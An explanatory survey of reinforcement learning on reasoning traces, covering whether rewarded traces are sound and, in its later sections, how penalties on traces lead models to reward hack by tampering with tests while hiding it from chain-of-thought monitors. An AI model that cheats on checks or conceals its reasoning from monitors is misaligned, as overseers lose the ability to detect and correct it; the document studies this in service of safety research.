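If data is scarce, the choice of method depends on what is missing. A few excellent traces can be enough for a capable base model. Du and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-32B to 17.1% on their contest problems with only 20 QwQ traces, while a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model without such training scored 11.7%. Training repeatedly on a small set can also work better than training once on a large one. Ren and colleagues got 61.7% on AIME 2024 from eight passes through 2,500 traces and 48.0% from one pass through 20,000, with the same number of updates. If questions with checkable answers are scarce, reinforcement learning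 can still work with as few as eight, but the Llama results suggest training a weak model on reasoning traces first.

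## Whether rewarded traces contain sound reasoning

Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers much more accurate without improving the soundness of its traces as much. A trace that reaches the right answer through a mistake gets the same outcome reward as a sound one. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they define good reasoning differently and partly because long traces are hard to check.

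### Four meanings of good reasoning

A trace can be good in at least four ways:

- Each step is valid, meaning that it is true or follows from earlier steps.
- The trace supports the answer, so anyone who accepted every step would reach the same answer.
- The trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers usually call this faithfulness.
- The trace is useful to a reader, for example for checking the answer or learning the method.

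A trace can have some of these qualities without the others, even on the cookie problem. One trace might read "A dozen is 6, so there are 8 × 6 = 48 cookies. Eight people share them, so each gets 48 ÷ 8 = 6." Both errors halve a number, so they cancel. Another might read "Beth shares the cookies equally. Six each sounds about right." A model that memorized the answer in pretraining might also write out the correct solution, but it would answer 6 whatever the trace contained.

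| Trace | Valid steps? | Supports the answer? | Reflects what produced it? | Useful to a reader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors cancel | No | Yes | Possibly | For finding the mistakes |
| Guess | Yes, apart from the guess | No | Possibly | As a warning to check the answer |
| Correct solution, memorized answer | Yes | Yes | No | For learning the method |

The verifier accepts all three. Reading a trace can show whether its steps are valid and support the answer, but not whether the answer depended on them. Testing that requires an experiment, such as changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

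### The argument that outcome rewards favor valid traces

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) argues that outcome rewards encourage valid reasoning even though the verifier checks only the final answer. For a given question, let p be the chance that the model writes a valid trace. Let α be the chance that a valid trace reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an invalid one does. The argument assumes that α is greater than β.

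The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group with standard deviation σ, the average GRPO advantages are

- (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for valid traces
- (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ for invalid traces

If α is greater than β, valid traces have a positive average advantage and invalid ones a negative one, so training should make valid traces more common. Suppose 30% of a model's traces are valid, and that valid traces reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and invalid ones 20% (β = 0.2). The average reward is then 0.41, and the average advantage is +1.00 for valid traces and −0.43 for invalid ones.

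Wen and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail, since a bias from pretraining might lead to the right answer for the wrong reason. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that this seems to happen on some hard examples, where correct answers kept coming from flawed reasoning throughout training, according to quality scores from GPT-5-mini.

The conclusion can also fail when the assumption holds, because some invalid traces reach the right answer more often than others. In the example above, the invalid 70% might include a shortcut that appears in 10% of all traces and always gives the right answer. If the other invalid traces succeed one time in 15, β is still 20%. But the shortcut's advantage is +1.20, higher than the +1.00 for valid traces. Training would at first make both more common. Once the average reward passed 0.9, valid traces would have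 a negative advantage and the shortcut would start to replace them.

### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outcome rewards let a model solve problems that its base model cannot. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training questions solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

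On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not add new kinds of reasoning. Chaudhry's result on integer problems fits this view, because the untrained model could solve nearly every one some of the time.

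In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted mistakes in reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 stages of the model's training, with no clear improvement. This result is consistent with the conclusion of Yue and colleagues, but it comes from a single small model.

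Later studies suggest that the limit is not fixed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training enabled the model to solve some problems it previously could not, but that it lost the ability to solve others, which hid the gain in pass@256. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to training that moves the model away from rare correct solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 from adding a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of the model's ability, though the teacher supplied information that an outcome reward does not.

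Pass@k can also give credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer to a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes counting a problem as solved only if the model succeeds in at least a set share of its attempts.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the traces for problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests, so lucky answers can't easily explain the whole pattern. The hand-checked sample is small, however.

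### Counting only attempts with valid traces

Wen and colleagues respond with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought). An attempt counts only if the answer is right and a judge also accepts the trace. If a model makes G attempts and D of them meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. Ordinary pass@K uses the same formula with the number of correct answers in place of D. If 5 of 100 attempts give the right answer but only one has a valid trace, pass@10 is 42% and CoT-Pass@10 is 10%.

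The judge was an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of a newer version of R1. Wen and colleagues used it to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using the DAPO system. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@K. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found valid solutions. Training did not improve results on Minerva.

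Some of the base model's correct answers came from bad reasoning. One AIME problem concerns a rhombus whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model assumed the rhombus was a square and placed the crossing point away from the origin, but still reached the correct answer of 480.

When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers that had valid traces rose from the start. After 180 steps the model got nearly all the easy training questions right, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained flaws. By then an outcome reward could do little to remove them, because groups in which every answer is correct provide no training signal.

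### How far to trust the judge

The advantage on CoT-Pass@K is only as reliable as the judge. Wen and colleagues ran the judge three times on each trace and reported results for traces that passed at least one check, a majority or all three. If the judge wrongly accepted a flawed trace 30% of the time and its errors were independent, the trace would pass all three checks only 2.7% of the time. But a model that misses a mistake once may well miss it again for the same reason, so repeated checks probably help less than this. The researchers also checked some verdicts on difficult problems by hand.

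*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the measure by inserting known errors into solutions, changing the reasoning and the final answer separately. The judges mostly responded to whether the trace and the answer agreed, and did not reliably detect errors in the steps. The judge Wen and colleagues used also accepted most wrong answers. Such a judge might pass the cookie trace with two canceling errors, because its steps lead to 6.

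CoT-Pass@K may therefore test whether a trace supports its answer more than whether each step is valid. The trained model's lead on AIME could still be a real improvement, since a judge that accepted everything would show no gap beyond the one in ordinary pass@K. But the lead is weaker evidence that the individual steps are right. The audit also found that the average difference between pass@K and CoT-Pass@K fell from 19.7 points to 4.1 between two generations of models. A judge that accepts nearly every correct answer would produce this drop even if the reasoning had not improved.

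A judge may also prefer longer traces. The prompt that Wen and colleagues used counts missing steps as errors, which could put a base model with brief solutions at a disadvantage. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) addressed this problem by testing its judge on 150 correctly answered easier problems for each kind of model output and comparing it with a second judge. It then compared two stages of training on 50 hard problems:

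| | Step 40 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer on one attempt | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Right answer and accepted trace on one attempt | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Share of right answers with an accepted trace | 79% | 69% |
| Problems solved with an accepted trace in 192 attempts | 27 | 26 |

Most of the later gain in accuracy came from answers whose traces the judge rejected. Wen and colleagues, however, saw the share of accepted traces rise during training, so the effect of training on this share seems to depend on the model, the questions or the judge.

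### Traces that do not mean what they seem to mean

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that people should not treat traces as a record of how a model solved a problem. They accept that writing a trace improves accuracy, but suggest this may be because training finds text that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not the text makes sense to a person. A phrase such as "aha" may only imitate the way people write. Kambhampati, who reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper for *Nature*, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that it is strange to train on outcomes alone and then believe that the system "learned something about the process".

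The main experiments behind this view use no model judges. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training trace listed the operations of A*, a standard search algorithm, in a fixed format, so a program could replay a model's trace and check every operation and whether the trace led to the path the model gave.

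For comparison, the researchers trained other models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze. They then trained all the models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. The table shows results on new mazes of the type used in training.

| Maze type | Training traces | Solved before GRPO | Valid traces among solved | Solved after GRPO | Valid traces among solved |
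|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Corridors without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

The swapped traces worked at least as well as the correct ones, even though they had nothing to do with the maze. A model trained on paths alone solved only 10.0% of the corridor mazes, so the traces did help. Mixing correct and swapped traces lowered accuracy, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggested that a consistent format matters more than correct content.

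The mazes with random walls also test the argument by Wen and colleagues. A valid trace must lead to the path the model gives, so α should be close to 1. Before GRPO, about 46% of attempts had both a valid trace and a correct path, and roughly 20% of the remaining attempts still found a correct path. α was therefore well above β, as the argument assumes. Yet after GRPO, the share of attempts with both a valid trace and a correct path fell to about 39%. The theorem covers training questions and these mazes were new, but they came from the same generator. Some kinds of invalid trace probably came to produce correct paths very reliably, like the shortcut in the earlier example.

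The validity test rejects a long trace for a single illegal operation, even though a reader might find the trace mostly sound. Models trained from scratch on A* operations lack the knowledge of ordinary language that a large language model gets from pretraining, but Valmeekam and colleagues found broadly similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the maze data. The experiments show that a trace can improve accuracy without being valid, but they don't show that the traces of most language models are meaningless.

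*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's trace affects its answer and how well a separate verifier can work out the answer from the trace. During training with outcome rewards, the trace's effect on the answer decreased on 19 of 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended close to zero. The trace became less informative to the verifier on 17 tasks. Where both measures ended low, training the model without a trace worked about as well or better. The model apparently did not need to reason in writing on these tasks, so an outcome reward gave it no incentive to write a useful trace.

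### What readers make of traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested whether the traces that help models most are also the easiest for people to follow. They fine-tuned models on different kinds of trace to answer questions about a passage, then asked 100 people to rate the traces, with 25 people rating each kind. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate models but were the hardest to follow. On five-point scales, people gave them 3.39 for interpretability and 4.59 for mental effort. Short traces that stated the type of question and the relevant fact were much easier to understand but produced less accurate models.

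The study also asked people how faithful a trace seemed, but readers cannot see what produced the answer, and a clear trace may just be more convincing. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a further experiment in which people could not check the answers themselves. Seeing a trace or a summary of one made them trust the answer more, whether or not it was right.

### Rewarding a better-written trace

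A developer can make trace quality part of the reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared several mixtures of step and answer rewards on small models. Giving 90% of the weight to the steps produced the highest trace validity score, 0.60. The thinking reward model described earlier uses a learned score instead. *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) has the model improve its own traces.

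With groups of eight, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes four solutions to a question.
2. If any is wrong, it writes four more in the usual way, and training continues as in ordinary GRPO.
3. If all four are right, the model rewrites each trace to make it more organized, coherent and accurate, then answers again from the rewritten trace.
4. If all eight answers are right, the rewritten solutions earn 1 and the originals earn 0.

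The rewritten solutions get an advantage of +1 and the originals −1, so training makes the original traces less probable even though their answers were correct. The method therefore gets a training signal from questions that GRPO would ignore, and it adds only about 10% to training time. The table shows averages over four tests in mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Judge's score out of 100 |
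|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 66.9% | 4,355 | 65.4 |
| | GRPO | 66.9% | 3,869 | 66.4 |
| | Self-rewriting | 66.2% | 2,835 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 78.2% | 4,243 | 72.1 |
| | GRPO | 78.2% | 3,887 | 72.0 |
| | Self-rewriting | 78.8% | 2,293 | 79.3 |

The larger model's traces became 46% shorter, although the rewriting prompt contained no instruction to be brief. Its accuracy rose by 0.6 points, which is too small a gain to mean much, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Rewriting a random half of the samples, instead of only those from questions the model had mastered, lowered the larger model's accuracy to 77.9%.

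The quality scores don't directly test whether the steps are valid. DeepSeek-V3 graded each trace for four flaws: dwelling on trivial points, skipping difficult ones, repetition and disorder. Penalizing two of these flaws also favors shorter traces, and ShorterBetter, whose reward depends only on correctness and length, raised the larger model's score by 3.2 points. Self-rewriting raised it by 7.2, so it seems to improve the presentation beyond what shortening alone achieves. But a clearly written trace with two canceling errors could still score well. The model also rewrites traces only for questions it finds easy, so a correct answer after rewriting is weak evidence that the new trace supports it.

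### Collapse into templates

Traces can also lose their connection to the question during training. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. They studied agents, models that act over several turns, and found that a model can write varied traces that would fit almost any question. On the cookie problem, it might write "I'll identify the quantities and work step by step" in one attempt and "Let me break this down carefully" in the next.

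Developers often monitor entropy to check that a model's outputs remain varied, but entropy can miss this problem. If X is the question and Z the trace, the total variety of traces splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Developers usually track H(Z | X), which measures how much traces vary across attempts at the same question. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much a trace depends on the question. In template collapse, I(X; Z) falls while H(Z | X) stays high.

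To estimate how much traces depend on their questions, the training program takes a batch of, say, 64 questions and calculates the probability of each trace given each question. If the traces depend on their questions, each should usually be most probable given its own. If they have collapsed into templates, the program will match traces to questions correctly only about 1.6% of the time, the same as guessing. The method needs no model judge. One version of the measure correlated with final performance at +0.39, while entropy measures correlated at −0.11 to −0.14.

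Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to questions on which all attempts earn similar rewards. These questions provide little information about what works, but the KL penalty and the bonus for high entropy still change the model in ways that don't depend on the question. They therefore kept only the questions whose rewards varied most in each update. This made traces depend more on their questions and improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming.

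Dependence on the question is a much weaker property than sound reasoning. If a model copied the numbers from the cookie problem into its trace and then guessed the answer, the trace would still be easy to match to its question. The maze experiments suggest that accuracy does not always require this dependence, since the swapped traces had no connection to the mazes they were paired with.

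## How rewards on a trace can hide what a model does

A trace can be informative even if it isn't a complete record of how the model reached its answer. When a model cheats on a task, its trace often describes the plan, so a reader can catch cheating that would be hard to spot in the output. If a developer penalizes these plans, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving honestly or by cheating without mentioning it, because the penalty depends on what the trace says.

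### Why silence can earn more than honesty

Suppose a model has to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, but the model can cheat by tampering with them. Passing earns a reward of 1, and the developer subtracts 1 if the trace mentions cheating.

| Behavior | Reward for passing | Penalty on the trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
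| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries honestly and succeeds | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On a hard problem, a group of eight rollouts might contain four open cheats, one silent cheat and three honest failures. GRPO gives the silent cheat an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38, so training discourages honest attempts as strongly as open cheating. On an easier problem, honest successes would get the same reward as silent cheats, and the penalty could make the model more honest.

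A model can leave its plan to cheat out of the trace only if it can cheat without writing the plan down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why traces reveal plans. On hard tasks, a model needs the trace as working memory, because it cannot carry out a long series of dependent steps while producing a single token. On easier tasks, it may tend to write out its reasoning anyway. A penalty can remove this tendency with little loss of performance. Removing text that the model needs is harder, although the model might learn to word it in a way that readers don't recognize.

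### Two penalties on stated cheating

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, first measured how much traces reveal without such a penalty. They had a second model look for cheating during the training of an advanced reasoning model. This monitor caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the traces, and 60% when it could read only the actions and outputs.

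The researchers then trained a less advanced model on coding tasks and rewarded it only if it passed the tests without alerting a monitor that read its traces. It cheated less than a model trained without this condition and solved more tasks properly. However, it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor eventually caught almost none of it. Early in training, the monitoring condition had made the model more capable without increasing cheating. The researchers could tell when this changed because they had a separate way to detect cheating, which a developer often won't have.

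The cheating in this experiment was simple and needed little planning. Baker and colleagues think more complex cheating may be harder to hide because the model may have to reason about it explicitly, but they expect this to become less true as models improve.

Google accidentally saw a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, when a penalty for reward hacking reached the trace. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

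| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in traces | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the trace left unmentioned | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two changes are relative to the starting level. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in the traces would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Hacking-related wording fell much more than that, so the model may also have described the hacks it still mentioned more briefly or vaguely.

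In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the trace, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The comparison does not show whether the penalty also increased hacking. Models often learn to hack more during training because hacking increases their reward, so the 26% rise might have happened without the penalty.

### Misleading traces from a KL penalty

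A reward can have this effect even when no one intends to penalize admissions of cheating. Many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which keeps the model's text close to what a reference copy of the model would write. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models on programming problems with known loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, but the models learned to use them. With a KL penalty, the traces more often described an honest attempt even though the submitted program used a loophole.

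The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which repeated the comparison three times with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model in a June 2026 follow-up and got the same result each time. In a single comparison with Qwen2.5-32B, the share of traces that didn't match the model's behavior was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

A small penalty could do this. Suppose the trained model gives a sentence about cheating a probability of 0.5, while the reference copy gives it 0.001. At the strength used in the experiments, β = 0.02, writing the sentence lowers the reward by 0.02 × log(0.5 / 0.001), or about 0.12 points. Passing the tests added 4 points, so a model that needed the sentence to cheat would keep it. But a model that can cheat equally well without the sentence gains 0.12 points by dropping it. The reference copy would often write a sentence about solving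 the problem honestly, so such a sentence incurs almost no penalty.

UK AISI tried two ways to reduce misleading traces. Applying the KL penalty only to the program, not the trace, roughly halved the share of misleading traces. Subtracting 0.5 points when a judge found that the trace did not match the behavior made nearly all the traces accurate, but the models still cheated. The models with accurate traces also misbehaved about three times as often in separate tests. This may be because a model that reasons openly about cheating learns a more general habit of misbehaving than one that has memorized a trick.

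These experiments used only three loopholes, which worked on every problem and were easy to memorize. UK AISI does not know whether leading laboratories use KL penalties in production, though it notes that the published training methods for DeepSeek and Kimi models include a KL penalty or something equivalent.

### How directly each reward depends on content

The table orders the rewards covered so far by how directly they put pressure on a trace's content, from least to most.

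| Reward | What it depends on in the trace | How the trace could become less informative |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Nothing | Indirectly, through training on outputs |
| Progress reward from sampled continuations | How each step changes the chance of a correct answer | The model may drop remarks that don't help it succeed |
| Format and language rewards | Tags and choice of language | Probably little, since the model can keep the same content |
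| Length penalty | Number of tokens | The model may do more of its reasoning without writing it down |
| KL penalty | Similarity to the reference copy's text | Unusual content, such as a plan to cheat, may disappear |
| Structure reward | Types of step and their order | The model may add steps for show |
| Step scorer or quality judge | What the steps mean and how good they seem | Doubts, mistakes and detours may disappear |
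| Penalty for stated bad intent | Whether the trace mentions misconduct | The model may misbehave without mentioning it |

This ordering is based on mechanism, not measured harm. The harm also depends on the task and the strength of the reward. For example, a strong length penalty could remove more information than a judge's score with a small weight. Baker and colleagues list shorter traces as a possible problem for monitoring but had not found this problem in practice.

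Even an outcome reward can affect the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two ways this can happen when the reward is based only on the output and favors outputs that look safe. First, the same network writes both texts, so learning to write safe-looking outputs can make its traces look safer too. Second, a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces the trace. This second effect is easy to see in GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The risk should be smaller when the reward checks only whether a number is correct, because such a reward does not favor any style of output.

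### Keeping rewards off the trace

Korbak and colleagues argue that the trace is informative partly because developers don't reward it directly. Training rewards outputs that look helpful and harmless, while under an outcome reward the trace only has to help produce a good output. The trace can therefore contain things the model has learned not to show in its outputs, including an intention to misbehave.

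Baker and colleagues recommend not applying strong direct rewards to traces, even if the resulting model is somewhat weaker or more expensive. They call this a "monitorability tax". A developer who doesn't want users to see offensive or dangerous text in a trace can have a separate model summarize it, instead of training the first model to write cleaner traces.

Anthropic has a similar policy but has not always followed it. In an April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic stated that it does not train against monitoring of traces, with two exceptions. It had selected some fine-tuning data using filters with access to traces. A technical error had also given reward programs access to traces in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, mainly in computer use, office work and a small set of scientific tasks. In some cases the traces reached preference models, which score how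 good a response seems. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Replacing the model's traces with paraphrases did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, which suggests that it was not using a hidden code there. However, this test cannot detect anything the model leaves out of its trace.

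Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes the repeated errors. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on traces and praises OpenAI for apparently not training against its own models' traces.

Some developers reward properties of the trace. One example is DeepSeek's language reward for R1, near the top of the table. A trace in a language that a monitor understands could be easier to check, so a policy of never rewarding any property of the trace might rule out some harmless rewards.

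Keeping rewards off the trace may not be enough to keep it informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes let models reason more without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace. They regard their measures of both abilities as imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) that safety researchers had raised this concern about OpenAI's Astra, which they said reasons less in visible text.

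### The case for rewarding the reasoning

Researchers who reward trace quality do so because final answers alone give a model too little to learn from. Developers who never rewarded the content of reasoning would have to give up methods such as DeepSeekMath-V2's grading of proofs, which often have no final answer to check.

There is also a safety argument for these rewards. Baker and colleagues note that earlier research had favored rewarding the reasoning process because models trained only on outcomes can reach correct answers through bad reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some of these rewards could make models substantially safer. They suggest that a developer might reasonably use a reward that greatly improved a model's behavior and made its traces only slightly less informative.

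The two positions conflict less when a trace contains the evidence for its conclusion. A reader can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. Suppose a model guesses that each person gets 6 cookies, then writes a correct calculation to please a judge. The reader can't tell that the model guessed, but the calculation still shows that 6 is right. But a trace that describes an action doesn't show that the action happened. For example, a model could tamper with a test and write a sensible account of repairing the program. Rewarding neat explanations could therefore do more harm in training agents than in training models to do mathematics.

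### Does judging validity carry the same risk?

When a reward penalizes stated intent to cheat, a trace that mentions nothing wrong gets the best score, even if it is nearly empty. A good judge of whether steps are valid would also penalize missing steps, so leaving things out would be a less effective way to raise the score. The developer also wants valid steps for their own sake, whereas nobody benefits when a model keeps cheating but stops mentioning it.

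But a validity judge can still reward a false account of how the model reached its answer. An admission such as "I can't derive this, so I'll guess" would probably score worse than a confident derivation written to fit the guess. If the judge misses the flaw in the derivation, training reinforces both the flaw and the confidence. The risk is greatest where the model can succeed without the reasoning it writes down, and the same is true of penalties on stated intent. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might apply such rewards to only part of the trace and leave the rest unrestricted.

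Some rewards on traces have made them more informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes a reward for how much the trace reveals about the output, whatever the output is. Let X be the question, Z the trace, O the output, and Y a property of the output that a monitor cares about, such as whether it cheats. Then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

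The method rewards the left side, which is the information the trace gives about the whole output. The first term on the right is the information the monitor needs, and the second is everything else the trace reveals about the output.

Under this reward, a trace that describes an honest repair earns little if the model then tampers with the tests, because the trace is a poor guide to the output. A trace that openly plans to cheat would earn more. The reward therefore encourages the model to disclose cheating but does not discourage the cheating itself, so the developer still has to penalize bad outputs or fix the loopholes. The second term can also raise the total without the trace revealing anything more about cheating, for example if the model writes harmless parts of its output in the trace first.

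In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and Bakker (2026) tested a reward of this type on three models whose traces had become less informative. The reward restored most or all of what monitors had lost. For models whose traces had not deteriorated, it improved monitors' predictions of unsafe behavior. These results and the accurate traces that UK AISI obtained by penalizing mismatches are good evidence that a reward can depend on a trace's content without making the trace less informative.

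Neither experiment rewarded validity, so they answer the question only partly. The tests of the thinking reward model and of self-rewriting measured accuracy and trace quality, but a trace can score well on both while hiding a guess or a shortcut. Korbak and colleagues list how different training pressures affect traces as an open question. A direct test would train two copies of a model on tasks with known loopholes, reward only one of them for valid reasoning, and compare how often each cheats and how often its trace reveals the cheating.
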